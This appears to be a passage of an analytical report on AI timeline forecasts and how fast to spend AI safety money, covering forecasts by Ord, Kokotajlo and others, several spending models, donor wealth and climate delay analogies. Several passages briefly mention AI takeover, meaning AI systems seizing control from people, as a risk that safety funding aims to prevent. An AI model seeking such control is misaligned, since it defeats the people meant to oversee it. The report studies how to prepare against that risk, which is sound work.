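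Kapoor and colleagues, who are among the people most sceptical of rapid change, are founding a research organisation, STABL, that will repeatedly test whether AI can carry out open-ended research, partly to provide early warning. In the milder case, with a threshold five years away, cutting the average wait for conclusive evidence from a year to six months lowers the expected cost from 8.3 to 5.5, a saving of more than a quarter of the price of the protection.

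In the more serious case, the same improvement saves nothing, because six months is still far too long to wait and the actor should buy protection now either way. Faster evidence would mainly help the actor decide what to buy next.

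## How uncertain timelines change what to prepare for

Which safety and oversight work to fund next depends on when the danger is likely to arrive. Forecasters disagree about that by decades, and most are unsure of their own forecasts.

### How wide the forecasts are

In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, a research nonprofit, Toby Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, by which he means AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but his 80 percent interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that it will arrive within five years.

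Forecasters known for short timelines are unsure too. Ord describes Daniel Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put the peak in 2028 but gave only a 27 percent chance of such AI arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 25 years.

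In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast an earlier milestone in August. They call it the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster | Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2029 | 2038 | About 2126 |
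| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI matching top experts | 2027 | 2030 | After 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | Automated coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The last three forecasters work together and draw on much the same evidence. The dates by which they see a 10 percent chance of automated coding fall within five months of each other, but their 90 percent dates span 40 years.

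METR's November report on Anthropic then moved many forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also moves strongly towards shorter timelines.

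Others are less convinced by the short forecasts. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. Naam points out that between June and October, the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than those forecasts imply.

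Some of the disagreement comes from how the questions are defined and worded. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question without changing the definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

None of these milestones marks the point at which a particular harm becomes possible. A model might help someone design a pathogen years before it could replace a company's researchers, so a planner has to adjust the forecasts for each danger. The forecasts by Lifland and his co-authors also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

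### Why the median is a poor deadline

An actor who aims to be ready on the median date has a 50 percent chance of being late. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the 1 in 10 limit for noisy triggers applies here too, and the actor should aim for the date that leaves only a 10 percent chance of being late. In March 2026, Ord put that date three years away and the median twelve years away. Work on a safeguard that takes three years to build therefore had to start that month.

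Two forecasters with the same median can also need different plans. Suppose another forecaster has a median of 2038 but is sure that the threshold will arrive between 2036 and 2040. On her forecast, she can wait until 2033 to start a safeguard that takes three years, without any risk. On Ord's distribution, there is more than a one-in-four chance that AI will have crossed the threshold by 2033.

Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution by US presidential term, which gives a 28 percent chance of arrival in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that, and 24 percent later. On these figures, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65 percent chance of preparing for the wrong one.

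Median forecasts also change faster than anyone can build most safeguards. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By August it was November 2027. Under even the most aggressive of the group's August models, the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report had less than a 4 percent chance. A surprise of that size is a reason to prepare for a wider range of dates than one forecaster's model suggests, though a single surprise does not prove that the distributions were too narrow.

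Planning only for the earliest dates is also a mistake. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. With a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. When someone's best option before considering AI would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best option about half the time after they account for AI.

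### What to do early and what to leave

Uncertainty about dates matters more for some work than for others, because an hour of effort can be worth far more in one year than in another. Ord set out the reasons in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, twelve years before his essay on broad timelines.

One reason to wait is that people predict the distant future poorly. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may later find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. The same work done later could use better information and tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

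Other considerations favour starting early. Course setting means working out which direction to take, and an earlier correction is worth more because less effort is wasted before it. Self-improvement, such as training staff or making an organisation run better, brings benefits in every later year. Growth turns an hour of work today into many hours later, for example by raising money or recruiting people who go on to recruit others. Ord thought work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much as other work.

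The fourth consideration is serial depth. Some work, such as the work on standards for Europe's AI Act, has to happen in stages, and adding people doesn't allow all the stages to be done at once. Ord was least certain about this one because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leave most research on specific dangers for later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is credible or attracts other researchers to work on it. General resources such as money and political influence hold their value better than specific research because people can use them against whichever danger turns out to matter.

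That advice relied on a distant date. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts with a median of 2040 overall and 2050 among its leading AI researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. His own median is now 2038, close to the survey's overall figure, but much of the time for growth has passed. A field that grows by 15 percent a year becomes 38 times as large in 26 years, about five times as large in 12, and 1.5 times as large in three. If AI arrives on the date by which Ord gives it a 10 percent chance, recruiting people who will recruit others achieves little more than having the first recruits do the work themselves.

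### Early arrival against late arrival

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that uncertainty about when dangers will arrive makes some direct research urgent, because only people working now can address the dangers that arrive soon. Many more people will have a chance to work on those that arrive later.

He compared an early case, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with a late case, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The value of a little extra work on either case is the probability that the case occurs multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves its safety problem.

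To estimate that second probability, he assumed that nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is. Suppose it is equally likely to need between 10 and 100 researcher-years, between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. The first 100 researcher-years then give a one-in-three chance of solving it. Raising the chance to two in three takes another 900, and certainty takes 9,000 more. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, so one extra researcher-year adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is the total work people will have done by the time they need the solution.

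Present work may also be less relevant than work done close to the event, which is Ord's nearsightedness again. Cotton-Barratt included it as a factor, n. With p for the probability of each case, the comparison becomes a product of three ratios:

Value of work on early arrival ÷ value of work on late arrival = (p early ÷ p late) × (n early ÷ n late) × (r late ÷ r early)

The third ratio is inverted because extra work is worth less where more work will be done. This form also assumes that people are about equally unsure how hard the two problems are.

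Cotton-Barratt asked his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their estimates. Their median answer put early arrival at 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. They judged present work 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival, and expected late arrival to receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by their estimates an extra hour spent preparing for early arrival was worth about three times as much as one spent preparing for late arrival.

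This calculation treats future work as fixed, whatever people do today. Cotton-Barratt's second model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and each field grows exponentially. Raising the total work done so far by 1 percent then keeps it 1 percent higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that 1 percent adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever AI arrives. The comparison is now:

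(p early ÷ p late) × (past work on late ÷ past work on early)

The researchers' median for the second ratio was 3, and multiplying it by 0.22 gives 0.66. This makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

The models give different results because they treat crowding differently. In the first, a researcher-year today is a small addition to the large amount of work others will do if advanced AI arrives late. In the second, its contribution grows with the field, so later researchers do not dilute it. Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

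If everything else stays at the 2015 medians, preparing for the early case is better under both models when its probability is above 25 percent, and under neither when it is below about 6 percent. These probabilities assume that one of the two cases occurs, so they exclude later arrival or none. Between 6 and 25 percent, the better choice depends on how much of today's work attracts more work.

The inputs are much less certain than a figure like 3.3 suggests. The first ratio has eight estimates and the others have five each, all from researchers at one institute. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimates and 153 with the highest.

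Using an average for future resources also overstates the argument for early work. Suppose the late case will receive either 2 or 18 times as much work as the early one, with equal probability. The average is 10, but the formula should use 3.6 because extra work is much more valuable if the multiple turns out to be 2. This lowers the product from 3.3 to about 1.2.

Cotton-Barratt warns that the result also depends a good deal on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the value of extra work instead falls with the square root of the total, the ratio drops from 10 to 3.2, and the two cases are almost equally worth working on.

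### The same sum with current forecasts

Anyone can rerun the first model with newer dates, because Cotton-Barratt's formula does not depend on where the boundary between early and late lies. The resource ratio, however, has to be reconsidered when the early period is shorter. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 percent a year. That community is a major source of staff and money for AI safety. If total work on AI safety grew at the same rate, it would be two to six times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027. Philanthropic funding has recently grown faster.

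The table keeps the 2015 figure of 1.5 for relevance. A result above 1 favours work on early arrival. The last column uses the growth model and assumes that people have done equal work on both cases so far.

| Early period and its probability | Late case gets 2 times the work | 6 times | 10 times | Growth model, equal past work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years, 18% (2015 median) | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
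| Within 5 years, 20% (Ord) | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| By January 2029, 28% (Kokotajlo, early 2026) | 1.2 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Before 2028, 50% (midpoint, Lifland and colleagues) | 3.0 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 1.0 |

With Ord's distribution, the result depends on how fast the field will grow. With the November forecast, direct work on early arrival is better in every column of the first model, and neither better nor worse in the growth model.

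The figures in the growth column could be too high. In 2015, people had done about three times as much work on the late case by the median estimate, so the early case was neglected. Ord now sees many more calls for work on very short timelines than on long ones, and suspects that specialists may be betting on early arrival rather than only hedging against it. If they have already done more work on the early case, the figures in the last column fall.

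Lead time limits the other columns, as it does in the delay formula. A safeguard that takes two years to build won't help if AI arrives in 2027, so anyone who believes the bottom row should favour safeguards that work within months, such as tightening access to existing models.

### The case for later scenarios

MacAskill and Taylor challenge the idea that effort counts most if AI arrives soon. They set aside how likely each date is and compare scenarios in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They accept the two arguments for concentrating on 2027, which are that fewer people are preparing for it and that an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is more likely. But they argue that a later date leaves more time for resources and understanding to grow, and that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future it saves is likely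 to go well.

To compare those futures, each of them estimated the chance that people would avoid each of four further failures in the century after escaping a takeover. The failures are control of nearly all the world's resources by fewer than 20 people, a catastrophe such as war or a pandemic, leadership by people with bad values, and a failure to reflect on values or reconcile different ones. Multiplying the four chances gives a score for each scenario.

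| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor's score | MacAskill's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill's scores are much lower than Taylor's, but they agree that 2035 is best. In 2027, the main drawback is the greater risk that a few people seize power. By 2045, it is the greater influence of authoritarian governments, especially China's. (Taylor's listed inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.16, which is still the lowest of her three scores.)

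Taylor's figures make preventing a takeover 1.29 times as valuable in 2035 as in 2027, and MacAskill's make it 1.54 times as valuable. If both dates were equally likely, focusing on 2027 would therefore make sense only for someone who could reduce the risk at least 1.29 or 1.54 times as much then as in 2035. Adding this as a fourth ratio in Cotton-Barratt's formula would lower his result from 3.3 to about 2.6 with Taylor's figures or 2.1 with MacAskill's. Both still favour preparing for early arrival, but the same adjustment could reverse a result close to 1.

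For most people, which timelines to prepare for depends on whether they do the work or fund it. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably do the most good by preparing for short timelines. They think funders should prepare for timelines closer to 2035, because new organisations need time to hire and train people, and funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a short time. If advanced AI arrives later, progress after AI research is automated would probably also be slower, giving funders more time to pay for AI workers that people can still control.

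MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover, such as by preventing coups, plan for AI to arrive around 2045. Such work matters only if there is no takeover, and the pair think a takeover is less likely if AI arrives late.

These scores are weak evidence. MacAskill and Taylor call the work a rough research note and say that making the estimates on a different day could easily have ranked 2027 first. The scores also depend on a view about what makes the distant future good. Someone who only wants to prevent deaths among people alive today has little reason to use them, and would instead compare how much risk can be reduced on each date. The distinction between workers and funders is more robust because it depends on how long it takes to spend money well.

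Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, divides the work in a similar way. In principle, each person should weigh an action's effects across all possible arrival dates for AI. But staff at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and school pupils on longer ones, even if they all agree on the odds. A government employs or can pay both kinds of people, so it has less excuse than an individual for preparing for only one date. Zvi's test for a plan is that it can be completed in time if AI arrives in 2027 and still works if AI arrives later.

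### Planning without a date

Ord thinks that many ministers, on hearing that the experts are unsure, will believe whichever arrival date they like best. A minister who prefers 2045 could find respectable forecasts to support it. But the evidence rules out neither 2029 nor 2045, and a policy that works only for the later date is a bet against the earlier one. Ord strongly recommends that governments do more to prepare for AI arriving early, but warns specialists not to neglect the possibility that it comes late.

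Sarma and colleagues suggest following the example of defence planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They use forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for, particularly plausible and serious ones for which nobody has a plan.

Ord thinks the uncertainty about timelines is very unlikely to lift before the events themselves, and METR's investigation gives some support to that view. Even after weeks inside Anthropic, METR found that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and it would not have been surprised by progress at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If ministers wait for the experts to agree, Ord expects them to have time only for knee-jerk responses, which are among the bluntest and least effective.

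## Models of how fast to spend safety money

A foundation with billions of dollars has to decide how much to give now and how much to invest so that it can give more later.

### Patient philanthropy

At 5 percent a year after inflation, a dollar grows to about $132 in a century. Supporters of patient philanthropy argue that donors who care about future people as much as present ones should therefore often invest and give later. The economist Philip Trammell set out the problem formally in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), allowing for changing interest rates and for other donors who fund the same cause.

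The standard result for someone who spends a fixed budget alone is the starting point of Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*. It gives the share of the remaining budget to spend each year:

Spending rate = r − (r − δ) ÷ γ

Here r is the interest rate and δ is the discount rate, which is higher for less patient funders. The third input, γ, measures how quickly extra spending in the same year loses value. When γ is 1, each doubling of spending does the same amount of extra good, and the best spending rate is δ. With an interest rate of 5 percent and a discount rate of 1 percent, the funder should spend 1 percent a year if γ is 1 and 3 percent if γ is 2. If extra spending loses value slowly enough and the funder is very patient, there is no best plan, because waiting longer always looks better.

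A capability threshold changes this result even for a donor with unlimited patience. If safety money is useless once AI crosses the threshold, the hazard rate of crossing it is added to δ. With the same inputs and a threshold ten years away on average, the best spending rate rises from 1 to 11 percent when γ is 1, and from 3 to 8 percent when γ is 2. With a threshold five years away on average, the best rate is 21 percent when γ is 1 and 13 percent when γ is 2.

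The best time to spend also depends on what other funders do. In Trammell's model of two funders who support the same cause but differ in patience, the impatient one pays for everything up to some date and the patient one pays afterwards. The impatient funder can spend freely at first because it knows the other has saved for later. A law that forced the patient funder to spend a minimum share each year would push money into years that already have plenty of funding. Trammell finds that if the patient funder is small, such a law would be almost as bad for it as confiscation of its whole fund.

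All this assumes that a dollar does good at the time it is spent, but safety research accumulates, and much of its value depends on how much of it exists when the threshold arrives. There is also little evidence on how the price of reducing risk changes over time. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that no simple model or empirical finding describes how this price changes for existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future.

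### Cook and Corlouer's equations

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to account for how research accumulates. It models a single funder who controls all AI safety money and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks, turns out well.

The funder starts with capital M of $4 billion. It grows at rate r and shrinks with spending on research, x_R, and on influence over AI developers, x_I:

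Yearly change in M = rM − x_R − x_I

Cook and Corlouer start r at 20 percent in 2022 and have it fall towards 8.5 percent. The starting figure is high because it includes money from new donors as well as investment returns.

Research, R, is a stock of knowledge, skilled people and safe models. With their best-guess inputs and spending in millions of dollars a year:

Yearly change in R = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

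The exponent of 0.3 means strongly diminishing returns. Spending $100 million in a year adds 4.0 units of research, and spending $200 million adds only 4.9. The second term removes 3 percent of the stock each year because old work loses relevance.

Influence, I, covers everything from personal contacts to laws:

Yearly change in I = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Returns diminish faster here. Influence also decays, with a half-life of less than three years, because the companies a funder has influence over may fall behind others. The first term includes I because having influence makes it easier to gain more. The competition factor, c, falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02, when influence costs 50 times as much as in 2015.

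The two stocks combine into preparedness, S:

S = [wR^0.3 + (1 − w)I^0.3]^(1/0.3)

The weight w reflects how much research matters compared with influence. In this formula, a funder can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other, but as the shortage grows, each further loss takes more of the other to offset.

If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance of success is:

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

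This is an S-shaped logistic curve. It is steepest at S₀, where the chance of success is 50 percent, and nearly flat when preparedness is very low or very high. The number l sets its steepness. In the medium-difficulty case, the chance of success is 10 percent if AGI arrives immediately, and preparedness has to rise by 22 units to bring it to 50 percent. In the hard case, the initial chance is 4 percent and the required rise is 64 units.

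Finally, the funder doesn't know the arrival date. The model multiplies the chance of success at each date by the probability p(t) that AGI arrives then, and adds up the results:

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

The last factor is a 2 percent discount rate, which mainly accounts for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest U. On the best schedule, the last dollar is worth the same whether the funder spends it on research, spends it on influence or saves it.

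The trade-off is easy to see in a simplified version of the model in Cook and Corlouer's appendix, which includes only research and no decay. The table gives the chance of success under this version for three fixed spending rates and three arrival dates, assuming $4 billion, 10 percent interest and the hard-case curve.

| AGI arrives after | Spend 4% a year | Spend 10% (the interest) | Spend 30% |
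|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| 10 years | 34% | 46% | 49% |
| 20 years | 91% | 95% | 85% |

Fast spending is better if AGI comes within a decade and worse if it takes twenty years. The 4 percent rate does worse than the 10 percent rate at all three dates, because returns diminish so strongly that spending a large fund later buys little extra research. The levels are not forecasts.

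### What the model recommended in 2022

Cook and Corlouer ran the full model for three levels of difficulty and three median arrival dates. The table shows the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital each year. The second figure in each cell is how much higher U is than under a constant rate of 4 percent.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
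| Easy | 25%, gain 38% | 18%, gain 18% | 15%, gain 12% |
| Medium | 30%, gain 39% | 12%, gain 15% | 10%, gain 12% |
| Hard | 35%, gain 12% | 8%, gain 6% | 5–6.5%, gain 2% |

Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3 percent a year, which is below the optimal rate in every scenario they modeled. The gains they report are relative, so a gain of 39 percent would raise a score of 0.20 to about 0.28. These figures are also less reliable than their decimal places suggest. For medium difficulty and a 2040 median, the paper gives a gain of 14.9 percent in its table but about 30 percent in its discussion.

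If safety is hard, a funder should spend faster when AGI is near and slower when it is far off. When AGI is near, the funder has to make progress quickly because there won't be a later chance. When it is far off, a little more spending now would barely help, so the funder does better to save for a later push, large enough to reach the point where additional spending helps more.

A month later, Cook added a version that draws nearly all the inputs at random instead of relying on single guesses. In that version, the best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. When the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. These figures rest on few simulation runs, but they support a much smaller increase than the 35 percent at the top of the original range.

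### Why a warning raises early spending

Cook and Corlouer also let the funder receive a "fire alarm", a reliable warning that AGI is about to arrive. If the warning comes six months ahead and the funder can spend 10 percent of its money in that time, U is 36 percent higher than without a warning. If it comes a year ahead and the funder can spend 20 percent, U is 56 percent higher.

In the model, a funder who counts on a warning spends more before it arrives, rather than saving more for it. The likely reason is the shape of the success curve. In the medium case, one more unit of preparedness adds 0.9 percentage points when the chance of success is 10 percent, but 2.1 points when it is 30 percent. If last-minute spending will raise the chance from 10 to 30 percent, each unit of research done years earlier becomes more than twice as valuable. Cook and Corlouer also assume that doubling the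 research stock makes last-minute research 1.23 times as productive, which is another reason to build it up early.

The result holds only on the lower half of the curve. A funder already near the top gains less from earlier work if a warning is coming. Cook expected the opposite effect in the randomised version, where he thought removing the warning would probably raise the best spending rate.

The size of the gains is doubtful for a more basic reason. Trammell, who commented on the model when it appeared, noticed that the value of last-minute spending depends on the unit of money. Cook and Corlouer meant such spending to be less productive than usual, so they lowered the research exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. Spending 10 percent of $4 billion in six months is a rate of $800 million a year. If the rate is entered in millions, the lower exponent cuts the result by about four-fifths, since 800^0.05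 is about a fifth of 800^0.3. If it is entered in billions, the lower exponent raises the result slightly, since 0.8^0.05 is slightly larger than 0.8^0.3. This problem does not affect the 5 to 35 percent range, because those runs did not include a warning.

### What better forecasts are worth

A funder who is wrong about AI timelines follows the wrong spending schedule. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) measures the loss by comparing the best schedule under a funder's old belief with the best one under the new belief, judging both by the new belief. It uses a short timeline with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039.

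A funder who is almost certain of the medium timeline, and then becomes almost certain of the short one, gains about 40 percent by switching spending schedules. A funder who changes its mind in the other direction gains about 20 percent by switching. But when safety is hard, the worst mistake is false confidence in a short timeline, because the funder spends money early that it will need later.

These gains assume that a funder changes their mind completely, which research on timelines rarely causes. If a study had a one in ten chance of doing that, a 40 percent gain would be worth roughly 4 percent in expectation. Cook found little or no gain when a funder's confidence in the short timeline moved by less than ten percentage points, and very little when it moved from 40 to 60 percent. He also pointed out that actual spending was below the best rate even for medium timelines. A funder deciding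 only whether to spend somewhat more therefore did not need to determine which timeline was right.

### A simpler model and a lower answer

Michael Dickens, who writes about philanthropy, built a model with six inputs in which a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. The date of AGI and the amount of research needed are uncertain. If the funder has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, people survive and the funder gets value from whatever money is left; otherwise, everyone dies.

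If the median date for AGI is 2050, spending in this model peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year. If the median is a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year. If the median is a decade away, the funder spends 5 percent a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2 percent a year if AGI has not arrived.

Dickens agrees with Cook and Corlouer that shorter timelines call for faster spending, but his highest rate is near their lowest. Much of the difference comes from how they value money left over after AGI. Cook and Corlouer's funder has no use for it, so saving is worthwhile only if it pays for safety later, while Dickens's funder also values having money afterwards. When Dickens gave leftover money no value in an earlier draft, his model's spending rates were far higher, in some conditions high enough to use up the entire fund within one decade.

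The best pace changes again when the scarce resource is people. Cook and Corlouer's second model has a stock of skills, trust and staff that can either grow or go into urgent work that soon loses its value. In the model's best plan, at most about 3 percent of this capacity goes into urgent work each year at first if the median forecast for AGI is 2040 or 2050, and 5 to 10 percent if it is 2030. Urgent work peaks after the most likely arrival date, because capacity is still growing quickly. A team that followed this plan would therefore have a substantial chance of still building capacity when AGI arrived.

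### How the 2022 assumptions have held up

The model has about 40 inputs that users can set, and most of the defaults are Cook's guesses. He says he thought about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. The estimate of available money became outdated fastest. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion in the effective altruism community, including $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX filed for bankruptcy 18 days after they published the estimate on 24 October 2022.

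Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, the starting capital would have been about half as large. In the model's sensitivity test, halving it lowers U from 0.317 to 0.219. Cook and Corlouer derived their growth rate of 21 percent a year from the rise in total wealth since 2015, and without his money the same method gives 6 or 7 percent. Less capital and slower growth both lower the best spending rate, but even at 5 percent growth, their best rate was above what funders were spending.

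The error has since reversed. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic may hold about $400 billion for philanthropy at current valuations. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports an estimate of $370 billion from the two companies' planned stock-market listings. Either figure is more than ten times the 2022 total. However, much of the money will go to causes other than AI safety, and its value depends on the two companies' share prices. In the model, a funder with ten times as much money should spend a much larger share of it each year, because it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve immediately.

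Timelines have shortened as well. In October 2022 the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040, and Cook and Corlouer treated 2030 as the short case. Several of the 2026 forecasts are at or before 2030, so people who accept them should use the first column of Cook and Corlouer's results. But their equations assume that money becomes research immediately, with no lead time for hiring.

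The assumption of a single funder has become less realistic. Berger expects new donors to defer to organisations such as his well under half the time. A spending rate for the whole community also does not apply to each donor individually. If total spending is too low and others won't change, a small donor who accepts the model should spend everything now, because total spending would still be below the best level. If others are already spending too fast, the donor should save everything, as Trammell's patient funder does.

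Cook and Corlouer considered their model's omission of outside research its biggest weakness, particularly for long timelines. If academics and companies would solve the problem anyway, the timing of philanthropic money hardly matters. Companies now do much more safety work than in 2022, so the gains in the table are probably too large. The model also assumes that spending can't affect when AGI arrives. A funder who could delay AGI through regulation would have a reason to spend more on influence, and to do so before competition makes it expensive.

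Actual spending has not followed the model. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, told Asterisk that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 percent a year. Berger thinks about 10 percent is plausible for the new AI donors. The OpenAI Foundation had holdings worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and made about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02 percent of its holdings. Reich says it has pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, which would be 0.6 percent. The foundation could not sell holdings of that size quickly at full price, but it is still choosing to save when it gives at such a low rate.

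### Saving for the intelligence explosion

Some researchers now argue for saving most of the money. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by the time AI is rapidly improving AI. Donors could then also hire as many AI workers as they wanted, so the shortage of skilled people that makes fast spending wasteful today would disappear.

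Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested giving away about 5 percent of a large donor's budget before the end of 2029. She and her colleagues at Manifund, a funding platform, would give 30 to 50 percent by then. Spread evenly over the period, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5 percent of today's budget a year, and Manifund's is 9 to 15 percent. Only Manifund's falls within Cook and Corlouer's range.

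Their main disagreement is over what a later dollar can buy. Carol N argues that other future donors already own AI shares, so their money will grow as fast as anyone's. In her example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all funding. If that donor waits and everyone's money grows tenfold, the donor will have $10 billion in a year when others give $1 trillion, or about 1 percent of the total. Comparing fractions of total funding is right if the returns to total spending are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, but it understates the value of waiting if AI workers make it possible to spend large sums productively.

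Whether waiting is better depends partly on how quickly returns to spending diminish. A commenter on *$1 billion is not enough*, a post about the OpenAI Foundation, asks whether a grantee would prefer $100 today or $10,000 in six years. In Cook and Corlouer's research equation, with an exponent of 0.3, spending at a hundred times the rate produces only four times as much research, so waiting is better only if there is less than a 75 percent chance that AGI arrives before the larger sum. If the money grew tenfold instead, the limit would be 50 percent. If returns did not diminish at all, the limits would be 99 and 90 percent. These limits ignore the growth of other people's money, which would lower them.

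High returns may also come at the wrong time. Forethought notes that shares in today's leading AI companies are the best investment if timelines are short, because on longer timelines the market may crash or rivals may overtake those companies. A donor who holds these shares is therefore richest in the scenario that leaves the least time to spend the money. Zvi, quoted in the replies to Carol N, adds that by then people will either have already lost or be winning with plenty of money available.

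Waiting can also slow learning about how to give well. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* suggests that donors will be wiser next year mainly because of what they do this year. New organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust, and Carol N doubts that a foundation can jump from small grants to enormous ones. MacAskill worries that his own argument fails if good philanthropy depends on real-world lessons that must be learned in sequence, since more AI labour would not speed those up. He favours spending now on whatever will let donors give more, and more effectively, later. Carol N replies that ordinary grants to new organisations do much the same thing.

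MacAskill and Davidson think the argument for waiting is much weaker for small donors. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that these donors should quickly fund neglected projects before the larger fortunes arrive, which it predicts will happen slowly and unevenly. A large foundation can't spend its whole budget this way, but it can make early grants that shorten the lead time for later ones.

Inside AI companies, the resource to save or use is computing power, which grows much faster than an endowment. In Gan's scenario, a fixed 5 percent share for safety provides twice as much computing power after six months as at the start. A company can therefore do far more safety research later without raising the share, though its models will have improved in the meantime.

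## What climate, pandemic and flood models say about delay

Economists and engineers have spent decades estimating the cost of preparing late for climate change, pandemics and floods. They have far more data than anyone has for AI, but some of their methods work without that data.

### Climate: reaching the same target later

*The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014), the best-known US government estimate, was published by the Council of Economic Advisers and describes two ways a late start can cost money. If governments make their planned emissions cuts late, more carbon dioxide stays in the air and the damage is permanent. Based on figures from the economist William Nordhaus, warming of 3°C instead of 2°C would cost about 0.9 percent of world output every year, and a fourth degree would cost another 1.2 percent a year. If governments instead keep to the original target,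 they have to cut emissions faster, which is more expensive.

The Council's main estimate is of the second kind. Its economists collected 16 studies containing 106 pairs of simulations. Both simulations in a pair have the same climate target, usually a concentration of greenhouse gases, but action starts later in one. Climate damage is then about the same in both, so the economists can measure the cost of delay as the difference in what it costs to cut emissions, without putting a price on the damage itself.

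| Method | Added cost per decade of delay |
|---|---|
| Average of the 14 pairs with a ten-year delay | 39% |
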